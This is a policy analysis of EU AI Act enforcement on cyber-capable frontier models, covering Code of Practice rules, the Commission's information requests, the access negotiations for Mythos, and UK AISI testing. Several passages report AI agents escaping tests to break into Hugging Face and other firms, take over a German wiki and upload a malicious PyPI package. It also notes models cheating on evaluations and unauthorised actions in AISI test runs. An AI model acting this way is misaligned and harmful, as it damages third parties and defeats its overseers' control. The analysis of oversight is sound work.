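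But the conditions are fairly strict. The earlier model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. Models from before that date were much weaker at hacking, so providers can hardly claim that the best current ones are similar. The newer model's benchmark scores must be no higher, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and its safeguards must not differ in a way that makes it more dangerous. A provider that had judged a model safe for 50 vetted organisations couldn't use that judgement to release a similar model to everyone.

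It is less clear whether a model that used the exception can serve as the comparison for the next one. If it can, a series of small improvements could add up to a large one without any outside evaluation. The AI Office could prevent this by insisting that providers compare each new model with the last one that outsiders tested. If the earlier model turns out not to be safe, the provider still has six months to find another comparison or carry out the steps it skipped.

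### When a rival releases first

A company that restricts its model may lose customers to one that doesn't, and company frameworks take this into account. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes a clause added to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in 2025 that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind considers rivals when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, reasoning that its own release adds little danger if an equally capable public model has few safeguards.

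Anthropic substantially rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. The original policy was stricter and committed Anthropic to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The current version has an appendix of commitments related to competitors and separately lists what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry.

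This flexibility to relax safeguards makes sense if attackers already have an equally capable model. But each company could justify relaxing its safeguards by pointing to the others, as it could under Article 55, and the first company to do so may have misjudged the danger.

No clause in the Code lets a signatory relax its safeguards because a rival did. A signatory can consider rival models when it estimates its own model's risk, since the Code lists market analysis as a source of information. The signatory must then show in its Model Report why the risk is still acceptable, and record any change to its safety and security framework in a log that goes to the AI Office. The framework must also be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research and practice, so one competitor's weak safeguards don't lower the standard.

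OpenAI's EU governance framework has no clause about rivals, so OpenAI could relax its Preparedness Framework and still owe the EU the safeguards in the governance framework. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for meeting that obligation, and its board oversees these risks for EU purposes. OpenAI could drop any restriction that goes further than the governance framework requires.

The Code's rules on protecting a model from theft stop applying once the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. This makes sense, since few people would steal a model when they can get a better one for free. The provider must still assess and reduce the risk of misuse.

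### Companies that have not signed

The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta and the Chinese companies behind the open-weight models GLM and Kimi are not among them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that Meta had declined to sign.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). This makes no difference for cyber offence, because that chapter contains all the steps described above, but xAI has to show in some other way that it complies with the copyright and transparency rules.

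A company that refuses to sign the Code must still notify the Commission and meet its duties under Article 55. It doesn't have to use the Code's tiers or write a Model Report, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* it must demonstrate compliance "through other means". If Meta released a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5, it would need its own evidence that its safeguards were adequate.

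The AI Office would probably compare that evidence with what signatories provide. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a "minimum standard of practice". A company that had tested its model only in-house, for example, would have to explain why it didn't need the outside evaluation that the Code generally requires. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, so a company that doesn't sign may also face a larger fine if something goes wrong.

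A company that has signed the Code tells the AI Office about its tests, safeguards and reasons for release at about the time it releases a model, and must update this information when it gives more people access. A company that hasn't signed has no duty under the Code to provide any of this, so the AI Office may have to ask for it, possibly after the public already has access.

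## The first EU enforcement steps after AI agents broke into outside systems

By early December 2026, the Commission had used only the mildest of the enforcement powers it gained on 2 August, the power to ask questions. It sent some questions after AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests. Those break-ins raised the issue of whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

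### From dialogue to recall

The AI Office still prefers to begin with informal compliance dialogues. Its formal powers escalate in steps, as Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026).

| Step | What the Commission needs first | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Nothing | Nothing, though silence invites a formal request |
| Request for information (Article 91) | A stated purpose and deadline | Supply accurate documents and answers |
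| Evaluation (Article 92) | Too little information to judge compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | Give access to the model, which can include source code |
| Measures (Article 93) | Grounds for thinking the measure necessary and appropriate | Comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | Pay up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

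The Commission doesn't have to take every step in the table. It can ask for information without holding a dialogue, or fine a provider without evaluating its model. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can issue a "qualified alert" about a model. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, as Stieffatre reported for the news service Agence Europe.

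A provider gains little by refusing to cooperate. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web, points out that the Commission can fine a company just for misleading it, refusing a request or blocking an evaluation. Article 101 caps these fines at 3% of turnover, the same as for the other breaches it lists, although Christoph gives the cap as 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

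### What the Commission has to show

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures where "necessary and appropriate". These requests are binding in practice, because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require mitigation measures, which could include better classifiers or vetting of users, only if it has evaluated the model and the evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the EU. The article sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Read literally, it would let the Commission take a model off the market on less evidence than it needs to require a better classifier.

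A court probably wouldn't accept that. Proportionality requires the Commission to show that no milder measure would work, and it could hardly do so without knowing what the model can do and how its safeguards fail. A restriction would probably need at least as much evidence as a mitigation measure.

The provider also has procedural rights. Under market surveillance rules that the Act extends to these providers, the Commission must give its exact grounds for a measure and, except in an emergency, allow at least ten working days for a response. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

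The Commission may also invite a provider to a structured dialogue before requesting a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. For example, a provider might offer to let only vetted organisations use its model to write exploits. Once the Commission made that commitment binding, the provider could no longer drop the vetting whenever it judged the risk acceptable. A company's own access restriction could therefore become a legal duty without the Commission proving a breach.

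Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. Settling this way would probably be quicker than ordering a restriction and defending it in court. But the provider writes the first draft, and Christoph warns that if early dialogues produce only vague assurances, other providers will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

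### The July break-ins

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that its systems had been broken into. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible and had been taking part in an internal evaluation, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

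According to McNeil (*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, 2026), Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies, which it treated as within scope, during a cybersecurity test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

### Questions to more than 30 companies

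Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, as Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

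In its requests, the Commission asked how providers protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent outside testing, and how they monitor models after release, according to Soares. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also lists copyright among the topics. The Commission separately pursued companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

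Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave more detail in October. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. None of the reported topics is customer vetting. The questions about how providers monitor the use of their models come closest, since a full answer would have to explain how the provider spots abusive accounts.

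Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

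The Commission is reportedly preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this to a Bloomberg report of 4 December that relies on unnamed sources. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not found that either company broke the law.

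Any penalty is probably a long way off. Christoph treats the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as the nearest precedent. The Commission opened its first cases within months of that law's duties taking effect, but none led to a fine in the first year. OpenAI has already replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as its flagship, so a decision about that model could arrive several generations late.

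The timing also complicates any fine. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins in July. Providers already had duties then, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August. EU law generally forbids applying a penalty to conduct that predates it. A fine would be easier to defend if it punished a provider for safeguards that were still inadequate after 2 August, or for a misleading answer to one of the requests.

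### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The companies' best argument is that Article 2(8) of the Act, as quoted by Apollo Research, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not cover testing and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from a test. The law's structure supports him. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described it to Soares as product legislation built around the moment a product reaches the market.

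The Commission replies that a provider's duties last from the start of the large pre-training run until the provider retires the model. This position predates the July cases, since Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) found it in the Commission's guidelines a year earlier. The wording of Article 55 also supports the Commission, because the risks a provider must reduce include those from developing a model.

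But that wording doesn't settle the matter. Article 55 may mean only that a company that sells a model must also answer for what happened during development, in which case a company that never sells the model might have no such duty. It would be odd, though, if a provider had to plan for risks during development but nobody could check whether it had done so until the model went on sale.

In October an unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower version of the argument. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison shows why the Commission wants to act, but it doesn't establish which article allows it to, since breaking into a company with European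 customers is not the same as supplying that company with a model.

The exemption also has an exception for testing "in real world conditions". An agent that accidentally escapes and reaches real companies doesn't fall under this exception, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data.

A more promising argument is that the model was no longer only in testing. Apollo Research reads Article 2(8) as applying only before any deployment, including deployment inside the company. If OpenAI's staff already used the research model for everyday work, the exemption might not protect OpenAI. In Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, a model that a financial company's staff use to produce advice for clients counts as being on the market, but one that only helps employees draft internal reports doesn't. A research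 model that writes much of the code for a commercial product falls between these two cases.

The companies could also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats this exemption as particularly complex. A company that does research to sell better models would have trouble proving that science was its sole purpose.

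The answer may therefore differ between the two OpenAI models. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol. If that release included the EU, any later test of Sol came after it was placed on the market, so OpenAI can hardly rely on Article 2(8). The Act covers the unreleased model if it shares a large pre-training run with a model OpenAI sells, since the two then count as one model. If the unreleased model came from a new run and did no commercial work, Scannell's reading is probably right.

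Incident reporting depends on the same question. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in. It did not report a May incident in which its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages, although Soares says it was required to. OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm, so it is unclear which reporting deadline applied.

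### Why limits on users would not have helped

A rule that limited only who may use a model after release, for example by requiring identity checks on customers, would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI itself was running the research model that broke in.

Delaying a release can make this problem worse. A company might hold back a new model for six months because it considers the model too dangerous to sell. Its staff will keep testing the model, often with few safeguards, because they need to know what it can do. If the Act applies only once a model is placed on the market, the company may have no Article 55 duties during those months for the model it considers most dangerous.

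The Commission's strongest power, recalling a model, doesn't help much here because nobody can recall one that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that even if a model had been released, its provider could reply that it has shut that model down and now uses another. He wants regulators to look at how to prevent the next incident, and suggests they could cut a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed the safety problem.

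A law aimed at such accidents would have to regulate the test itself, including what an agent can reach and how quickly staff can stop it. A bank that Anthropic or OpenAI has vetted for an access programme can lose control of an agent during a penetration test just as a developer can, so a provider could require a sealed-off test environment for access to its most permissive models.

### Staff and skills

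The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules after Mythos (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). She added that most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

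Other counts differ somewhat. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people. McNeil reported at the end of July that the AI Office was adding 38 people, some of whom may be included in the 36. By any of these counts, the unit has little more than one person for each company that received a request in August. This ratio slightly understates the unit's capacity, since other staff can handle copyright and only a few companies have models as capable as Mythos 5. But the unit must also cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

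Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission in May that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The Commission has answered its critics by defending the existing rules and pointing to outside help. Virkkunen has called the rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Even if she is right, adequate rules don't resolve a complaint about staff. The Scientific Panel has 60 members, and the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).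 The Commission can also turn to ENISA for help with cybersecurity, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos.

ENISA and the panel can help the AI Office, but only by advising it. The Office still has to decide what counts as a breach and defend that decision against companies with far more engineers and lawyers. It also needs access to the models, which The Next Web reported in July that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get, including for Mythos.

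An Article 92 evaluation of a strong cyber model would be hard even with access. AISI, a better-established tester, has had trouble with models that cheat. The AI Office or its contractors would also need a test environment that the agent can't leave, which OpenAI and Anthropic had failed to provide.

Enforcement would carry political risks even with more staff. US President Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office needs political backing as well as resources and expertise.

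The AI Office also has to find out about incidents before it can investigate them. After the Hugging Face break-in, Benifei complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". OpenAI had also informed the AI Office, so his complaint applies more to the Parliament than to the regulator. But the Scientific Panel has warned that many incidents may go unreported, and the RubyGems case suggests it is right. The AI Office now has a confidential channel through which people who work with AI providers can report possible violations, so it no longer relies entirely on what companies choose to disclose.

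## The EU's negotiation for access and its planned guidance

The EU spent about five months of 2026 trying to get access to Mythos. It had to negotiate because no EU law gives a public agency, a hospital or a bank the right to use a model that its developer has restricted. The Commission now plans voluntary guidance on which European organisations developers should give access to. The guidance aims to help European defenders get access and does not require developers to exclude anyone.

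### From April to September

Most of the organisations that Anthropic admitted in April were American, and none was an EU body. Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that by 11 May the Commission had held four or five meetings with the company and still had no access. That month 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen, calling for ENISA to get access. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

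OpenAI moved faster, saying on 11 May that it would offer the Commission's AI Office both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026, *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model*). The offer also covered European businesses, governments and cybersecurity authorities, according to Quartz. Raconteur reported that Deutsche Telekom and the Spanish bank BBVA were among the companies that already had GPT-5.5.

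Anthropic made its own offer around the start of June. After a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, it invited the Commission to arrange access for ENISA, provided the EU first set up a secure way to use the model (Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*). ENISA was to be the first EU agency in Project Glasswing (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). The two sides still had to agree on terms, and an ENISA source told Pisonero Hernández that access was not yet confirmed (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). The US export directive of 12 June then interrupted the talks.

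Reports differ on when ENISA could first use Anthropic's Mythos model. On 17 June, CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) listed ENISA among the organisations with which Anthropic had shared it. But on 1 July the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). On 7 July, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that ENISA had gained restricted access.

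The Commission was in the best position to know, and the other two accounts probably counted Anthropic's offer as access. If so, ENISA got working access sometime between 1 July and 10 September, when the Commission confirmed that the agency was testing Mythos 5. By then, ENISA had also received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

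The Next Web contrasts ENISA's five-month wait for Mythos with its wait of about a week for GPT-6 Astra. The contrast is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI had just released Astra, while Anthropic never made Mythos generally available. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a better comparison, since OpenAI restricted that model too. OpenAI offered it to EU authorities within days of its launch, so a developer could evidently give the EU access quickly if it wanted to.

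### What ENISA received

ENISA has Mythos 5 but not the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released to vetted partners nine days before the Commission's announcement. Anthropic allows the agency to use the model only for defence, and the two sides had argued for months over the nature and scope of access, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. An insider told Techzine that AISI hadn't received 5.1 either, so Anthropic may not have been singling out the EU.

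The rest of the terms are not public. The Next Web points out that neither side has disclosed which configuration ENISA is testing. A test with some safeguards switched on could make the model look much weaker than it is. It is also unclear whether "defensive use" lets ENISA measure how well the model can carry out attacks, which a regulator would most want to know.

ENISA got access for its tests by agreement, though The Next Web treats them as an early example of the AI Act at work. The Act's power to demand access belongs to the Commission, which can use it only to evaluate a model, so even a successful demand would not let a hospital scan its own software with the model. The Commission has drafted detailed rules for these evaluations, including how it would choose independent experts (Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*).

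### The planned Blueprint

On 7 July the European Commission presented its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence. Its main measure on access is a "European Blueprint", a guidance document that the Commission will write with ENISA. The Commission accepts that developers may have good safety reasons to restrict a model. It objects that they often don't disclose their criteria or how they choose, which may delay European authorities and operators of critical infrastructure.

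| Part of the Blueprint | What the Commission plans | What it has not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Different criteria for EU institutions, national authorities, critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers | Who goes first when places are scarce |
| Security conditions | Admitted organisations must not create undue risk | Who inspects them, and who is responsible for a leak |
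| Applications | A mechanism to streamline access for eligible organisations | Deadlines, reasons for refusal, appeals |
| Early notice | Providers tell the EU about access programmes they are planning | What happens if they don't |
| Shared knowledge | Organisations with access to a model exchange what they learn | How this fits with providers' confidentiality terms |
| Loss of access | Steps for the EU to take if a provider or foreign government cuts off a model | What those steps are |

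Early notice might have helped most in the Mythos case. Anthropic wanted a secure set-up before it admitted ENISA, and the EU began work on one only after the offer in June. If ENISA had known about the programme in March, it could have started arranging one before Mythos was announced.

The Commission promised the Blueprint for the last quarter of 2026. Its web page *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* still describes the Blueprint as yet to be developed, and as of early December the Commission does not appear to have published even a draft. The criteria for deciding who gets access are therefore unknown.

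The companies have since changed their programmes. When the Commission wrote its plan, Anthropic was choosing the members of Glasswing itself. Since October, anyone has been able to apply under its published tiers, which addresses part of the complaint about secrecy. The Blueprint could now be most useful for the highest tier, where the US government, but not the EU, has a say in who gets access.

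The list of organisation types also omits the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software, though the Commission could add them because the list consists of examples. The plan deals with them through a separate pilot scheme, in which sponsors such as national governments or infrastructure operators support important open-source projects with skilled people or AI tools. A sponsor with access to a restricted model would have to run the scans itself and send the maintainers the results, because OpenAI, for one, forbids customers to share credentials.

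The Blueprint will suggest safety measures that complement the Code of Practice, which already mentions staged access as an option. It will not instruct providers to refuse anyone access. A provider could follow all of the Blueprint's advice on giving Europeans access and still sell the same model to anyone else who can pay, unless Article 55 stopped it.

### Evaluators and a testing platform

AISI had access to Mythos Preview in April, and explanations differ as to why the EU did not. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic wanted the best outside testers with little bureaucracy and a low risk of leaks. He called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with AISI. Bertuzzi instead reports that the leading labs have favoured AISI because it has no regulatory power. Schaefer also reports that Washington opposed Anthropic widening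 access.

The Commission's plan would help mainly if Law is right. The Commission will launch a call to set up a European capacity for evaluating AI models. This capacity must cover cybersecurity, and the Commission expects it to be operational in 2027. The Commission will also propose criteria for the outside evaluators that the Code requires and clarify what qualifications they need. After a few years of good work, European testers could have the reputation that AISI has now.

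If developers are avoiding the regulator, the new testing capacity may not reassure them, because it will support the AI Office's regulatory work even though it won't certify models. The Code also requires providers to give the AI Office any available reports from external evaluators. A developer that wants to keep its test results from the AI Office would still have reason to go elsewhere. If the US government was the obstacle, better testers in Europe would make little difference.

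ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre plan to open a secure testing platform by the end of 2026, where power companies, public authorities and others can try models on simulated systems before using them on real ones. A grid operator, for example, could check whether a model finds flaws reliably and whether its repairs break anything.

The day before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, after a misconfigured test left it connected to the internet. A well-built shared platform could spare each operator building its own sealed environment and perhaps making the same mistake.

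But participants must arrange their own access to a model and pay their own costs. An operator that Anthropic or OpenAI has rejected can use the platform only with other models, and a small water company may not be able to afford it. Joint procurement might help with both problems, and the Commission has promised to explore it.

### Whether guidance can move a US company

The Commission's planned guidance is weak because guidance can't bind any company, American or European. The AI Act does bind American providers that supply the EU market. Virkkunen told reporters that the plan would include no new legislation and that the Commission would concentrate on enforcing existing rules, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*.

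The Commission gained its main enforcement powers less than a month after presenting the plan, which is a reasonable reply to critics who think the EU has too little power over dangerous models. But none of those powers lets the Commission order a provider to give defenders access to a model, so the complaint about access remains unanswered. Bertuzzi concluded that the EU had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access.

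The Blueprint could still influence companies. A provider that admits European organisations has to justify the risk to the AI Office. If the Commission's own guidance recommends certain checks on users, a provider that carries them out has a good argument that its vetting is adequate. This would make it legally easier to admit Europeans, whom the AI Act otherwise gives developers some reason to leave out of a limited release.

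Several member states could also buy access together under a contract, which, unlike guidance, would bind the developer. They could ask for a named version of a model, a notice period before any withdrawal and a fixed number of users. A developer with more customers than it can serve might refuse these terms, but OpenAI and Anthropic compete for this business.

Neither method works if a foreign government cuts off access. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* stresses that AI tools help defenders only if their access is reliable and uninterrupted. In June, a US directive ended that access within days of a model's release, and a contract with Anthropic would not have overridden it. The Blueprint's measures for loss of access will therefore have to rely on substitutes, such as a second provider or a downloadable model that European organisations have already tested. If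 both providers are American, a single US order could cut off access to both.

Some members of the European Parliament think the EU should depend less on American companies. Sandro Gozi told Schaefer that Europe could not rely on private companies or on decisions taken elsewhere to understand its own vulnerabilities. Aura Salla argued in Parliament that the main dependency was on infrastructure, since Europe had strong research but too few companies at the frontier.

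The Commission largely agrees, and has given a European consortium computing time to develop an advanced open-source model. But it estimates that the EU would need to invest hundreds of billions of euros to build its own frontier models. The Record compares the €200 million the plan cites for AI security research with the roughly $125 billion Meta alone was likely to spend on capital investment in 2026. For at least the next few years, European defenders who want the strongest models will mostly have to ask American companies for them.

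### More users and more leaks

Wider access raises the risk of leaks. In April Anthropic said it was investigating a report that outsiders had accessed Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems. The group had reportedly been using the model since its release, though not for attacks. David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people probably had access through the admitted companies, and that this made a leak almost inevitable.

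Suppose, for illustration, that each admitted organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider gain access, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39%. With 200, roughly the size of Glasswing after its expansion in June, it is about 87%. Adding ENISA to those 200 would raise the chance by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so fear of leaks was a weak reason to exclude one careful agency.

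Admitting 1,000 more European operators on the same terms would make a leak practically certain. But if security conditions cut each organisation's chance of a leak to 0.1%, the chance of at least one leak among all 1,200 would be about 70%, lower than with the original 200. The Blueprint's security conditions could therefore matter more than the number of organisations it helps to admit. However, the organisations that most need help, such as small hospitals, are often the least able to meet strict conditions.

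Anthropic can close a stolen account but could not take back stolen parameters. The harm from a leaked login depends on how long the company takes to notice, and the April group had reportedly been using the model for about two weeks. Products such as Claude Security, which give customers only the model's results, reduce the harm further.

### A legal right of access

A law could give certain organisations, such as every operator covered by the NIS 2 Directive, a right to use restricted models. A European bank that a provider had turned down would gain more from this right than from the Blueprint. But Article 55 would still require the provider to reduce the risk from its model, including the risk from users it had not chosen. The law would need an authority to vet those users, and would have to release the provider from at least some responsibility for them.

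The right might also fail where Europeans need it most. If it applied only to models on the EU market, a developer could avoid it by not supplying anyone in the EU, as Anthropic perhaps did in April. If it also covered other models, the EU would be ordering a foreign company to start doing business there. During a US export ban, the company would have to break either American or European law.

A narrower right looks more workable. The EU could require providers that run an access programme there to publish their criteria, decide within a fixed time and give reasons for a refusal. This would address the lack of transparency that the Commission complains about, while leaving providers free to reject organisations with poor security. It would also help organisations that OpenAI rejects, which currently get little explanation.

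### Competition law on refusal to supply

European organisations could already try to use competition law to get access. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant company from abusing its position, and refusing to supply can be an abuse. The traditional test comes from *Bronner*, a 1998 case about a newspaper's home-delivery network. As the law firm Paul, Weiss summarises it, the product must be indispensable, the refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition in a related market, and the company must have no objective justification.

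A European bank would almost certainly have failed this test with Mythos. OpenAI was offering a similar model, so Mythos was hardly indispensable. The bank also wanted Mythos to protect itself, and a refusal that leaves a bank less secure doesn't eliminate competition in banking. A European company that sells code scanning would have a better case, because it competes with Anthropic's Claude Security.

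In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice made it easier to challenge some refusals of access by dominant companies. Google had refused to let an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google cited security concerns among its reasons, but Italy's competition authority fined it €102 million, according to the law firm Noerr. The court held that a refusal can be unlawful even if access is not indispensable, provided the dominant company built its platform for others to use.

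Anthropic offers Mythos to outside organisations, so a complainant could argue that the easier test applies. But *Bronner* remains important. According to LexBlog, the court in a 2026 ruling on formerly state-owned facilities applied the *Bronner* criteria to owners that had paid a competitive price and made their own decisions. A developer that paid for its own model could try to rely on that reasoning. The European Commission (2026) treats access restrictions and refusals to supply under separate headings in its guidelines of 3 September, so a complainant would first have to establish which kind of case it had.

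Under either test, the complainant must show that the developer is dominant. That would be hard because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have strong cyber models and the lead can change within months. The developer could also defend a refusal on security grounds, and Anthropic's evidence is probably stronger than Google's was, since AISI's tests support it. The defence would be weaker if a developer gave American banks access but refused European banks with equally good security.

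Competition law is also slow. Italy fined Google in 2021, and the Court of Justice ruled on the case four years later. The Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases, but it would need preliminary evidence of an abuse. It would also need to show a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition, which a hospital's fear of being hacked would not establish.

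## The United Kingdom's voluntary testing and the proposal for a regulator

No AI-specific UK law lets a public body order a developer to restrict who may use a model. Yet AISI was already testing Mythos Preview in April, when the EU was still asking for access. Anthropic had shared the model voluntarily, and the government fears that a law compelling developers to share models would put such arrangements at risk. A parliamentary committee thinks the arrangements are too weak to rely on and wants the UK to have legal powers over the testing and release of models.

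### How AISI gets a model

The UK's testing arrangement dates from November 2023, when leading AI companies at a summit at Bletchley Park agreed to let governments test new models before release. The agreement was voluntary, according to Computer Weekly. The UK government later signed legally non-binding memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

In practice, a developer gives AISI early access, and AISI tests the model, tells the developer what it found and publishes some of the results. AISI can ask for more time and for a version without safeguards, which it needs to measure what the model can do. The developer can refuse either request. Anthropic, for example, gave AISI only a brief first round of testing on Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and had apparently not given it Mythos 5.1 by September.

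In May 2026 a minister told Parliament that AISI was "one of the only labs in the world" that had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed models, according to Westminster Brief. Engaging with a company does not necessarily mean testing all its models. Two years earlier, after reports that developers were not keeping to the agreement, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government which models AISI had tested, which it had been unable to get, and whether any developer had declined to make changes. The committee's chair at the time, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to publicly name developers that did not submit their models, Wired-Gov reported. Without a statute, publicity is about the only sanction the government has, and it works only on companies that care about British public opinion.

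A foreign government can also affect AISI's access. On 12 October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that Britain had spent the past few weeks working with the labs and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He confirmed that AISI was now testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The talks suggest that AISI's access had been at some risk, although Britain had passed no law that could have discouraged the companies from granting it.

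### What AISI can do with its findings

In July 2026 AISI reported that it had checked 122 test runs for unauthorised actions and found 19, in 10 of the runs. That is about 8%, and if the runs were independent, the true rate is probably between 5% and 14%. AISI tested the models with the providers' safeguards switched off, so the result is more relevant to access programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak, whose users get models with fewer safeguards. It doesn't show how often the public versions would take such actions.

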